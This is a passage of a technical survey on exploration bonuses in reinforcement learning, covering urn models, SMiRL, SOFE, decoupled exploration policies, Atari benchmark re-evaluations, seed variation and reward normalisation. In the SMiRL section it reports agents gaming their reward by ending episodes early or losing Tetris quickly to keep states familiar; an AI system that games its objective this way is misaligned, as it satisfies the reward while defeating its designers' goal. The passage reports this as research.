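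Suppose the agent considers only the next reward $r$ and picks each room with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random its choices are. This probability is proportional to $q^{1/\tau}$ with the familiarity reward and to $q^{-1/\tau}$ with the novelty reward. At $\tau = 1$, the familiarity reward gives Pólya's urn and the novelty reward gives Friedman's urn.

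| Reward | Temperature | Chance of repeating the first choice | Long-run share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.5 | 0.80 | All to one room, left or right |
| Familiarity | 1 | 0.67 | Random, anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Familiarity | 2 | 0.59 | One half each |
| Novelty | 1 | 0.33 | One half each |
| Novelty | 0.5 | 0.20 | One half each |

The long-run shares follow from theorems that Pemantle surveys. By these theorems, a familiarity reward can give one outcome or many depending on how randomly the agent chooses, so the sign of the reward alone doesn't determine how many there are.

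A learning agent also tries to collect reward over many steps, which the theorems about urns don't cover, but whole plans can be compared in this example. Over ten visits, an agent with the familiarity reward does best by always entering the same room. Either room gives a total of −2.40, while five visits to each give −7.93, so there are two best plans with opposite occupancies. With the novelty reward, the best total is 7.93, which the agent gets from five visits to each room in any order, so all 252 best plans have the same occupancy.

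We can reasonably infer that familiarity rewards are more likely than novelty rewards to make runs diverge, but there are exceptions on both sides. If one room is much more predictable than the other, every run with a familiarity reward may find it. With a novelty reward, a few unlucky payoffs can still leave one run on the wrong arm of a slot machine. The theorems on repulsion also concern the visit record, not the policy. Two agents that circle a ring of rooms in opposite directions have the same record but different policies, and policies may keep alternating even after the record settles.

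Count bonuses, unlike both rewards in the table, fade. Benaïm and Raimond prove that if the transition probabilities approach those of a fixed chain with a single long-run distribution, the visit record converges to that distribution. A fading bonus therefore leaves no lasting difference between runs if the rest of the agent's decision rule is fixed. But differences can persist if the agent also learns its value estimates from the data the bonus led it to collect.

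### Surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning

SMiRL, the method of Berseth and colleagues, is the best-developed example of a familiarity reward. During each episode, a density model with parameters $\theta$ tracks the states seen so far, and the agent's reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \ln p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

In Tetris, the model stores how often each square of the board has held a block. If a square has been empty in nine of the ten frames so far, leaving it empty contributes $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$ to the reward and filling it contributes $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$. The expected total reward over an episode is at most minus the sum of the states' entropies, so raising it pushes the learner towards a narrow, predictable range of situations.

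The agent observes the augmented state $(s_t, \theta_t, t)$, which makes the reward a fixed function. It needs the step number $t$ because that determines how far one new state moves the averages. Berseth and colleagues conclude that standard algorithms keep their usual convergence properties. This mathematical conclusion about the augmented problem doesn't show that the deep networks they trained reach an optimum. It also doesn't cover their version with a learned image encoder, although they found that the changing encoder did not hurt results.

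Without any task reward, SMiRL learned to play a small version of Tetris almost perfectly, with no losses by the end of training. Random network distillation and the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues did worse as training went on, because they sought new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows. SMiRL also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom and to make a simulated humanoid fall less often. These results are averages over 6 seeds for the games and 12 for the humanoid.

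SMiRL suits environments that become disordered if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, the estimated entropy of the states was 5.2 with SMiRL, 17.1 with random play and 18.6 with random network distillation. In the Atari game RiverRaid, SMiRL's entropy was slightly higher than that of random play.

An agent can also reach familiar states without achieving the designer's goal. In Doom, agents learned to end episodes as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting scene. In Tetris, they could keep the board predictable by quickly stacking pieces in one tower and losing. Berseth and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of training episodes and, in Tetris, continuing the episode after a loss so the record kept accumulating.

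Another of their experiments resembles changing the balls an urn starts with. They filled the density model's initial record with a Tetris board, either a box or a checkerboard, and the agent built a similar pattern. The reward rule was the same each time, but changing the starting record changed the agent's target.

However, an agent that plans ahead can depart from its early record. In a maze with pursuing enemies, SMiRL agents searched for doors to a safe room, accepting more surprise at first in return for much less later. They needed an added count bonus to discover this strategy in training. The count bonus encourages novelty over the whole of training, while SMiRL rewards familiarity within an episode.

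$\theta$ resets between episodes, so a habit that forms by chance in one episode doesn't carry over through the density model, although the policy's weights persist. A record kept over the learner's whole lifetime would be closer to Pólya's urn. Berseth and colleagues leave surprise minimization across episodes to future work, and their averages over seeds don't show whether different runs settled into different habits.

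### What neural network training changes

The theorems rely on conditions that neural network training usually breaks:

| Condition in the proofs | Typical neural network training |
|---|---|
| Each step moves the record by about $1/n$ | Learning rates may stay constant, and buffers discard old data |
| Probabilities change smoothly with the record | A greedy policy can switch actions after a tiny change in values |
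| The record, or slowly changing hidden variables, fixes the next step's probabilities | Network weights, the optimiser's internal state and stored data all matter, and can change quickly |
| The walker can keep reaching all the relevant states | The agent may stop visiting some of them |
| The process runs forever | Training stops |

The shrinking steps matter most for the claim that early luck lasts. The proofs require step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, which limits the total effect of the noise. With a constant learning rate, the noise never dies out, and a run can move from one stable point to another. Its final policy may then depend more on when training stops than on how it began. Discarding old data can have a similar effect, because the early record eventually disappears.

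Runs stopped after a finite time can differ even if they all have the same limit. In the urn that adds 1,000 balls of one colour and one of the other, for example, runs would still be far apart at any practical stopping time. A difference between seeds at the end of training therefore doesn't prove that the process has several resting points, since it may have only one that no run has had time to reach.

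## Controlled experiments on learning under a changing bonus

Neural network training violates most of the assumptions of these theorems, so we need experiments to measure how much trouble a changing bonus causes in practice. The most informative experiments keep the same bonus and vary how the learner handles its changes, for example by showing the agent the bonus state or by training a second policy that never receives the bonus. Forbes and colleagues' tests of shaping corrections changed the bonus itself. Lee and colleagues' grid-world test computed an exact optimal policy for every reward, so its agents never had to catch up with a changing reward.

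### Showing the agent the bonus state

Creus Castanyer and colleagues call their method Stationary Objectives for Exploration, or SOFE. The agent earns the usual bonus but also receives $\phi$ as an input. Depending on the bonus, $\phi$ is the table of visit counts, an elliptical bonus's matrix $C$ (or just its diagonal), or the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian density model. A separate network extracts features from $\phi$, and the policy combines them with features of the ordinary observation. This gives the agent many more states to learn about, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect neural networks to generalise across a larger set of states more easily than they adapt to a changing reward.

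The first tests had no task reward. Agents explored three mazes of 32 × 32 squares. The bonus was either $1/\sqrt{N}$ or 1 for a first visit, and the counts either reset each episode or lasted throughout training. The learning algorithms were DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning; A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly; and PPO with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Agents that received the counts as input generally covered more of the maze. They also covered more of a large 3D map with lava, water and jump pads, where the counts covered a 24 × 24 grid of regions. Agents with an entropy bonus covered more of one maze when they received the density model's parameters as input. The 3D and entropy results are averages over six seeds.

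Coverage is close to what these bonuses reward, so the tests mainly show that the agents became better at collecting the bonus. Agents can do that without becoming better explorers, as the alarm environment showed for count bonuses. Viteri and colleagues prove that a reward for surprising observations also fails in that environment, because agents that maximise it skip inspection at every discount factor below 1.

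A maze with a goal gives more direct evidence about task performance. The goal takes 75 coordinated actions to reach, and agents without a bonus never got there in training. PPO, A2C and PPO with an LSTM came close to the best possible task return, but only when they could observe the counts. The counts helped even the LSTM agent, which could in principle learn to count visits itself. This is less surprising with lifelong counts, because a memory that resets each episode cannot reconstruct visits from earlier episodes.

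Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested the elliptical bonus on image inputs for 100 million steps, using a policy that already had an LSTM. In MiniHack, where the agent crosses six rooms, agents solved the task with the plain bonus alone. In Procgen's mazes, where the layout and artwork change every episode, agents reached the goal consistently only when they could see the matrix. In 100 simulated apartments they had not trained in, agents that saw the matrix covered more of the space.

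These experiments compare agents over a fixed training budget, so they can show that one agent learns faster, but not that its policy would eventually settle. They also do not establish how close the final objective is to the task. With SOFE, the agent still trains on the task reward plus the bonus. In the goal maze, the bonus evidently did little harm at the weight used, though a larger weight could have drawn the agents away from the goal. There seems to be no independent replication of SOFE from 2025 or 2026, although one could easily have gone unnoticed.

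### A fixed reward or a map

An agent given a table of its visit counts can determine both the bonus and where it has been. Knowing where it has been is useful even if the reward never changes. For instance, an agent searching for a hidden goal wastes less time if it can see which corridors it has already tried.

In one SOFE experiment, Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested how agents use the counts by giving a false table to PPO agents that had trained with episodic counts. The table marked every square but one as visited, and the agents headed for the remaining square. This result fits both explanations, because that square offers the largest bonus and the map shows where it is.

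The experiments omit an obvious comparison, an agent that sees the counts but receives no bonus. Agents without a bonus never reached the goal in the goal maze, so this agent might fail there simply because it would have no reward from which to learn to use the counts.

A better test would record one agent's visits and use the counts to set a second agent's bonus. The second agent's reward would still change throughout the episode, but its own movements would no longer cause the changes. The experimenter could then choose which table of counts to show the second agent.

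| Bonus depends on | Counts shown | Agent can work out the bonus | Agent can see where it has been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own visits | None | No | No |
| Its own visits | Its own | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded visits | None | No | No |
| Recorded visits | Recorded | Yes | No |
| Recorded visits | Its own | No | Yes |

The SOFE experiments compare the first two rows. If SOFE works because the reward becomes predictable, showing the second agent the recorded counts should help it, and showing it its own counts should do little. If SOFE works because of the map, the agent's own counts should help instead. Both explanations may be partly right. Each episode would need a new recording, so that the agent couldn't memorise the changes. The goal would also need to be in a new place each time, near enough for the agent to sometimes find it by chance.

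### Training a second policy on the task reward alone

A designer can also keep the changing reward but not use it to train the final policy. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, train two policies at once. The exploration policy $\pi_\beta$ acts in the environment and learns from the task reward plus $\lambda$ times the bonus. The exploitation policy $\pi_e$ learns only from the task reward, using the data that $\pi_\beta$ collects.

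Since $\pi_e$ learns from another policy's actions, A2C and PPO need a correction. They multiply each sample's effect by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

If the explorer takes an action 1% of the time and the exploitation policy would take it 50% of the time, each sample of that action counts 50 times. DQN can learn from another policy's data without this weighting.

Schäfer and colleagues tested the method in two environments, with five seeds and 100,000 training episodes per run. DeepSea is an $N \times N$ grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and chooses left or right. It reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 1, only by going right every time. Each move right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, so the best return is 0.99. In Hallway, the agent walks along a corridor to a goal that may have more empty squares beyond it. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching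 the goal and another 1 for every 10 steps it stays there, with a penalty of 0.01 for each step spent moving right or staying put. The bonus conflicts with the task in Hallway because the best policy has to stop exploring and stay at the goal.

The table shows how the weight of a count bonus affected A2C in the smallest DeepSea, with $N = 10$, and in a hallway with 10 squares before the goal and 10 beyond it. Each number is the average return over 100 evaluations spread across training.

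| Bonus weight λ | DeepSea, one policy | DeepSea, decoupled | Hallway, one policy | Hallway, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.58 | −0.09 | 0.80 |

When the bonus weight is well chosen, decoupling doesn't improve performance in these experiments. It helps when the bonus is too large, because a single policy then optimizes for the bonus, while a separate exploitation policy still learns the task from the same kind of data. In Hallway, decoupling does worse when the bonus is tiny. A2C scores 0.93 in this version of DeepSea even without a bonus, so the DeepSea half of the test mostly measures how much a bonus can hurt performance.

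Slowing the bonus's decay had a similar effect. When each visit to a state in DeepSea raised its count by 0.01 instead of 1, the single policy's score fell from 0.99 to 0.08. Decoupled A2C's score fell from 0.97 to 0.44, and decoupled DQN's only from 0.98 to 0.85. But decoupling did not always make an algorithm robust. Decoupled PPO was sensitive to both settings in DeepSea, and decoupled DQN scored below zero in Hallway for most weights.

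The Hallway scores also show that the right objective doesn't guarantee the right policy. In the short hallway, going to the goal and staying there earns 1.80, while stepping back and forth between the goal and the square to its left earns 0.85. Most single-policy agents and some decoupled ones learned to step back and forth. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that agents rarely discover the reward for staying because each step of staying brings a small penalty. In the hallway with 20 squares before the goal, decoupled A2C with a curiosity bonus reached a peak average of 1.08, with four runs at 0.70, the score for stepping back and forth, and one at the optimum of 2.60.

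An exploitation policy can go wrong even with a fixed reward because its training data keep changing. In DeepSea with $N = 14$, some drops in its return seemed to coincide with unstable values of $\rho$. Schäfer and colleagues got steadier returns by adding a penalty that kept the exploration and exploitation policies close together. In a smaller test with three seeds, they trained the explorer on the bonus alone. The explorer never achieved high returns in DeepSea, but the exploitation policy solved the task using the explorer's data. The exploitation policy can therefore optimize the task reward alone while the bonus stays at full strength, as long as the explorer visits what the task requires.

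### DeepSea with both methods

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with decoupled training in DeepSea. Their figures for the decoupled agents match those of Schäfer and colleagues, but they left out the agents that Schäfer and colleagues trained with a plain count bonus. The table includes those agents.

| Agent | N = 10 | N = 14 | N = 20 | N = 24 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, plain bonus | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
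| A2C, counts shown | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| A2C, decoupled | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| PPO, plain bonus | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| PPO, counts shown | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| PPO, decoupled | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| DQN, counts shown | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| DQN, decoupled | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

SOFE's best result is with DQN at size 30, where it scores 0.42 ± 0.33, against 0.10 ± 0.10 for decoupled DQN. But at size 24, PPO scores only 0.07 ± 0.15 with visible counts, against 0.63 ± 0.27 for decoupled PPO. PPO also scores lower with visible counts than with the plain bonus at all five sizes, as does A2C at four of the five. Neither group tested DQN with a plain count bonus, so we can't tell from the table how much of DQN's success comes from seeing the counts.

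Other differences also weaken the comparison. The two groups used different code and settings, and Schäfer and colleagues tuned their settings on size 20. All their decoupled agents explore with A2C, so the decoupled DQN learns from A2C's data, while the DQN in SOFE collects its own.

The scores may not measure the same thing. Schäfer and colleagues average theirs over all of training, which penalises an agent that learns late. For example, Decoupled DQN at size 24 averaged 0.53 but peaked at 0.79, which is what four successful runs out of five would give. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say they averaged their scores over 100,000 evaluation episodes. If those episodes came after training, the comparison favours SOFE.

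The evidence for SOFE is therefore much better in the mazes than in DeepSea, because the same group ran maze agents with and without visible counts.

### An explorer that keeps up with its bonus

Creus Castanyer and colleagues object that decoupling protects only the exploitation policy, and that the explorer still has to learn from a changing reward. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried to make the explorer adapt faster. They point out that an agent whose policy changes only between episodes may travel to the most novel state and stay there until the episode ends, even though the novelty wears off after a few steps. Out-of-date bonuses in the stored data make this worse.

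In their method, DEEP, the exploration policy learns from the bonus alone. The system recalculates the bonus whenever it uses a stored transition, and it updates the explorer more often and in larger steps than usual. It also corrects the explorer's value estimates for actions that the agent has seldom tried:

$$Q^+ = wQ + (1-w)\frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad w = \sqrt{\frac{N}{N+c}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an untried action has a value of 100, as if it led to endless new states. If the constant $c$ is 1, the learned estimate $Q$ has a weight of 0.71 after one visit and 0.95 after ten.

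The task policy learns only from the task reward, as in Schäfer and colleagues' method, but it also helps choose the agent's actions in training. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to the product of the probabilities that the task policy and the explorer give it. If the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the explorer gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the agent takes the middle action 43% of the time and each of the others 29%. This avoids actions that are new but hopeless for the task.

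Whitney and colleagues tested the faster updates separately in an empty 40 × 40 grid with no task reward. An agent with the plain bonus covered the grid much faster than one moving at random, and adding the faster updates sped up coverage further. This is fairly direct evidence that slow adaptation hinders exploration, though the test doesn't show which of the changes mattered most.

A second test isolated the bonus's effect on learning the task. The agents started with 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy, so they already had evidence of where the goal was. DQN without a bonus quickly learned the best route, while a single policy with the bonus kept exploring. DEEP's task policy learned the route as quickly as plain DQN, even though DEEP explored far more than either of the others during training.

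The main experiments used four simulated control tasks, each in its original form and in a harder version with sparse rewards and a narrower range of starting positions. Whitney and colleagues ran eight seeds of soft actor-critic alone, with a bonus added to its reward, and with DEEP. They tried bonus weights from 0.01 to 10 and chose the best overall. On the original tasks, the added bonus made soft actor-critic significantly worse on two and no better on the other two. On the harder versions, it helped on two and hurt on two. DEEP was never worse than soft actor-critic, and it learned the harder versions much faster.

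They also trained an agent with separate value estimates for the task and the bonus but only one policy, which maximised their sum. It never did better than the ordinary bonus agent. Separating the value estimates was evidently not enough when a single policy was still trained on both rewards.

Random movement can outperform DEEP. In a corridor with a very small goal close to the start, it found the goal sooner because DEEP spent its time covering the rest of the corridor.

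The task policy optimizes the task reward throughout training, so its objective is right without the bonus having to fade first. None of these experiments tests whether the explorer ever settles, and the method doesn't need it to. They measure performance over limited training, so an agent with a plain bonus might catch up once the bonus had shrunk.

### Episodic bonuses and the agent's memory

Both decoupling methods give the task its own policy. An agent might instead be able to use a single policy if it can remember well enough what it has already explored. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested five kinds of memory network and a network without memory. They trained each network on 10 seeds with no bonus, 10 with the elliptical bonus, and 10 with NovelD, which rewards the agent for moving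 to a less familiar observation the first time it sees it in an episode. The agent never saw $\phi$, and the network that computed the bonus had no access to the agent's memory.

In MysteryPath, the agent has to follow an invisible path to a visible goal. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends. In the cue task, there is an object near the start, and the agent must pick the matching one at a distant junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. Its view is narrow, so it has to go and look for the first object. The table gives success rates late in training.

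| Network | MysteryPath, no bonus | MysteryPath, elliptical bonus | Cue task, no bonus | Cue task, elliptical bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In MysteryPath, the same bonus raised success by 0.46 with one network and by 0.03 with another. It made an agent without memory perform worse, because trying new squares doesn't help an agent that forgets which ones failed. In the cue task, the agent only has to remember one of two objects, and most of the networks did well once the bonus had led the agent to look.

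These results make the map explanation of SOFE more plausible. In a task like MysteryPath, a display of past visits would probably help even without the bonus. The study isn't conclusive, since a better memory could also help an agent predict its bonus.

Malegaonkar and colleagues expected the bonus to improve what the networks stored. To check, they trained simple classifiers to read facts about the path from the memory of three of the networks, with two seeds each. GatedDeltaNet's success rate rose from 0.17 to 0.62 with the bonus, but the classifiers did hardly any better on its memory. They did slightly worse on the other two networks. The bonus seems to have changed the agent's experiences more than the way it remembered them.

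### When the bonus changes the outcome but not the optimum

Malegaonkar and colleagues also changed the task reward in MysteryPath. In one version, each step off the path carried a penalty of 1/128. This left the best policy unchanged, since a perfect agent never leaves the path. Yet without a bonus, every network ended with a success rate of 0.00. The agents learned to stay on squares that had proved safe, and none of them reached the goal once in 20 million steps.

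Either bonus restored RetNet and GatedDeltaNet to between 0.55 and 0.59. NovelD's average bonus per step was only 0.3 times the penalty, so it can't have worked simply by outweighing the penalty. Here the bonus determined the final result of learning, even though the penalty had not changed the task's best policy.

In another version, the agent earned 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. This reward already taught the agent what to remember, and adding the elliptical bonus lowered the average success rate of the five memory networks from 0.49 to 0.39. With NovelD, the rate was 0.51. The elliptical bonus averages about 0.02 per step, or more than 2.6 over a full 128-step episode. In the original version of MysteryPath, reaching the goal is worth only 1, so the agent may have a reason to delay reaching it. The experiments don't show whether the bonus changed the best policy or just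 made it harder to learn.

Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that a bonus cannot change the best policy in a simplified version of their third task. The agent sees a sequence of $k$ symbols and has to repeat them in reverse. The first mistake ends the episode, and every observation looks the same while the agent is answering. The theorem covers any nonnegative bonus, at any weight, that depends only on the observations so far.

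The proof compares an agent that gets $j$ symbols right with one that gets $j+1$ right on the same sequence. The second agent sees everything the first one sees and then continues for longer. It therefore collects at least as much bonus, and it also earns more task reward. When the task reward comes only at the end, in proportion to the number of correct symbols, one more correct symbol delays the reward by a step, so the proof also needs

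$$\gamma(j+1) > j \quad\text{for every } j \le k-1.$$

With $k$ symbols, the condition is $\gamma > (k-1)/k$. The experiments used 10 symbols and $\gamma = 0.99$, which is above the required 0.9. The condition isn't necessary if the agent earns a reward for each symbol as it goes. In both cases, the same policies are optimal with and without the bonus. The theorem fully covers the elliptical bonus, but it covers NovelD only up to a single first-visit bonus, because NovelD also uses the observation that follows the action.

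The result holds for every bonus of this kind, so the best policies stay the same even if the bonus keeps changing during training. The proof depends on success making the episode longer. It would fail in MysteryPath, where success ends the episode and stops the bonuses.

The theorem does not establish whether an agent will learn the best policy. In the experiments, neither bonus changed any network's success rate by more than 0.08. The LSTM repeated the whole sequence correctly in more than 90% of episodes, while RetNet never learned to do it.

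## Benchmark and replication evidence on variation between runs

The controlled experiments compared averages over a few runs, mostly in small environments. Benchmarks cover more games and implementations, so they better show how much a result depends on each of these and on the seed.

### The Atari re-evaluation

During the 2010s, researchers reported higher and higher scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but they used different learning algorithms and very different amounts of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested how much of the progress came from exploration bonuses. They added four bonuses in turn to the same learning algorithm, an improved version of DQN called Rainbow: pseudo-counts from two different density models, the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues, and random network distillation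 (RND). The agent without a bonus explored by ε-greedy, picking a random action with a small probability.

They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then ran the agents on 60 games for 200 million frames, averaging over five runs. The table gives final scores for Montezuma's Revenge, three other games with sparse rewards, and four games where at least one bonus made a large difference. The pseudo-counts come from the simpler density model.

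| Game | No bonus | Pseudo-count | Curiosity | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 11,821 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 12,133 | 11,595 | 2,675 |
| Elevator Action | 75,946 | 0 | 75,606 | 76,118 |
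| Enduro | 2,153 | 2,185 | 32 | 2,176 |

Exploration bonuses improved scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no visible advantage over ε-greedy on the other six games with sparse rewards. On Gravitar, every bonus did worse than ε-greedy. Across all 60 games, the bonuses hurt about as much as they helped. RND, the newest bonus, did no better than the older pseudo-counts even on Montezuma's Revenge.

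A bonus can also ruin a policy that was doing well. In Enduro, the curiosity agent's average score fell from 1,683 after 50 million frames to 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million, while the agent without a bonus stayed near 2,150.

Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned the pseudo-count and RND bonuses on five easier games, because tuning on Montezuma's Revenge could have favoured bonuses that are too strong for other games. Their overall findings did not change. When they extended some runs to a billion frames, most scores on the sparse-reward games levelled off or fell, and only RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge. They suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus, because it replays rare and surprising transitions more often.

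The study tests bonuses rather than complete systems. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), notes that it used only RND's bonus formula and left out other techniques that had been critical to RND's original results.

No one seems to have repeated the 60-game comparison with current agents. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests RND and other agents on six Atari games, with three runs per agent. On Gravitar, RND rose well above the other agents and then fell back to the level of the paper's own method. Three runs are too few to tell whether this is typical.

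### Seed variation in random network distillation

Burda and colleagues reported that RND averaged 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,497 for PPO without a bonus. They ran 3 to 10 seeds per experiment, and individual runs could be far from the mean. With 32 parallel copies of the game, agents with a memory averaged 7,570 after 1.6 billion frames, but one of those runs visited all 24 rooms of the first level and once scored 17,500. With 1,024 copies, the mean was 10,070, and one run averaged 14,415.

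In a footnote, Burda and colleagues report a large discrepancy between their results for one setting, averaged over five seeds, and an informal replication of its best version with ten different seeds. They think the discrepancy probably arose because scores in this game depend heavily on discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room, though small code changes between the two experiments may also have contributed.

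Suppose, for illustration, that runs that go left end at 4,000 points, runs that go right end at 10,000, and each is equally likely. The true average is 7,000, although no run scores that. In 37.5% of five-seed experiments, at least four of the five runs go the same way, and the average is off by at least 1,800 points. Two accurately reported experiments with the same code could easily produce averages of 5,200 and 8,800.

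Variation between runs is a bigger problem when papers quote the best run. Bellemare and colleagues ran five trials of their pseudo-count agent, and one trial consistently scored 6,600 on Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues give 6,600 as the result of that work, while Burda and colleagues list 3,700.

Changing the seed also changes more in RND than in a count-based method. If the seed sets the weights of the frozen target network, each seed gives a slightly different bonus function even before the agent acts.

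### The same bonus in different code

*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reimplements eight bonuses in a single library and compares the results with published ones. Most of the differences are large.

| Task | Bonus | Published result | RLeXplore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 | Curiosity | 0% | 60% |
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 | RND | 0% | 60% |
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 | RIDE | 25% | 12% |
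| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | RND | 0% | 82% |
| Super Mario Bros. | Curiosity | 30% | 30% |
| Procgen, 200 mazes | RND | 1.7 | 5.0 |

The percentages are success rates and the Procgen figures are average rewards. RIDE rewards an agent for actions that change its learned description of the scene. In the 11 comparisons Yuan and colleagues list, their version did better in nine, tied in one and did worse in one. They had studied which settings work best, so this is not a neutral test. Still, a method's rise from 0% to 60% in new code is far larger than the change most seeds would cause.

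The experiments changed one feature of the bonus code at a time, with PPO's settings fixed, to find out which details matter. They used Super Mario Bros. without task rewards and the larger DoorKey with its usual sparse reward, with 10 seeds and runs of 10 million steps each.

Without some form of reward normalisation, agents failed to explore with almost every bonus. Rescaling observations by their running mean and spread generally improved scores and reduced the variation between runs, and RND scored zero in Super Mario Bros. without this rescaling. Orthogonal initialisation of the bonus networks' weights, a standard scheme that keeps signals at a similar scale from layer to layer, usually gave higher and steadier scores, but for RND it helped in Super Mario Bros. and hurt in DoorKey. Adding an LSTM to the policy made some bonuses much less effective.

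Other choices have no consistently best option. Yuan and colleagues found that separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus helped in Procgen's mazes. Burda and colleagues had found no benefit in Montezuma's Revenge when both rewards stopped at the end of the episode, and Whitney and colleagues found none in their control tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) uses RLeXplore's recommended settings, which normalise different bonuses in different ways, but the best initial bonus weight still differed between environments. It was 0.25 in MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that includes DoorKey, and 0.1 in Procgen and Atari.

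### How normalisation makes an ordinary reward depend on the past

Running normalisation divides each reward by an estimate of how much rewards have varied so far. This keeps rewards in a range that suits a neural network, but also makes them depend on the learner's history, even if the original reward was fixed.

Suppose a quiet room gives a task reward of 0 or 1 at random, and a risky room gives −2 or 3. The system divides each reward by the standard deviation of all raw rewards so far (leaving out the reward being rescaled, for simplicity). An agent visits the quiet room six times and receives three 0s and three 1s, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and a raw reward of 1 would become $1/0.5 = 2$. The agent then visits the risky room ten times and receives five of each reward. The standard deviation of all 16 rewards is 2, so when the agent returns to the quiet room, a raw reward of 1 becomes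 $1/2 = 0.5$. An agent that had stayed in the quiet room and received equal numbers of 0s and 1s would still get 2 for the same raw reward.

Dividing every reward by the same fixed number does not change which policy is best, but reward normalisation divides by a number that changes during training. Value estimates therefore mix rewards on different scales. Shaping corrections can also fail, because their terms no longer cancel when divided by different numbers. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the features of modern training that affect whether optimality guarantees still hold.

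If the system normalises only the bonus, the balance between bonus and task shifts. *DEIR* (2023) uses

$$\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the bonus's mean and standard deviation. After each batch of experience, the old estimates keep a weight of 0.9 and the new data get 0.1. If every raw bonus suddenly fell to a tenth of its size, the normalised bonus would at first shrink too. But $\sigma$ would follow, and after 50 batches the differences between normalised bonuses would be back to about 96% of their old size. A bonus that fades in theory may therefore never fade in practice, and the proofs for fading bonuses would not apply. Subtracting the mean also turns every below-average bonus into a penalty.

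*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) ties the task reward directly to past bonuses. The method multiplies a task reward of 0 or 1 by

$$\eta\,\frac{\bar r_I}{1-\gamma_I},$$

where $\bar r_I$ is the running mean of the normalised bonus, $\gamma_I$ is the bonus's discount factor and $\eta$ is a constant. With $\eta = 1$ and $\gamma_I = 0.99$, a success is worth 2 when the mean bonus is 0.02, and 0.5 when it is 0.005.

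### What a resumed run needs

Long training runs often stop because of crashes or time limits. In *TopoExplore*, for example, Carlson (2026) lost a curiosity agent's results on 46 of 189 test worlds when the cloud machines running it were lost. To continue a run as if it had never stopped, the system has to save much more than the policy.

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Policy and value networks, with the optimiser's running averages | The next update depends on all of them |
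| Bonus state: counts, density model, or predictor network and its optimiser | It fixes the current bonus |
| RND's frozen target network | A new target makes familiar states look unfamiliar |
| Normaliser means, spreads and sample counts | They set the scale of rewards and inputs |
| Replay buffer: contents, order, priorities and any stored bonuses | They determine which data the learner uses next |
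| State of every random number generator | It fixes later actions, samples and game events |
| State of the environment and of the agent's memory | The run may stop in mid-episode |
| Step counter | Bonus weights and exploration rates may follow a timetable |

An exact repeat also needs the same code and settings, and sometimes the same hardware, since parallel calculations can round differently.

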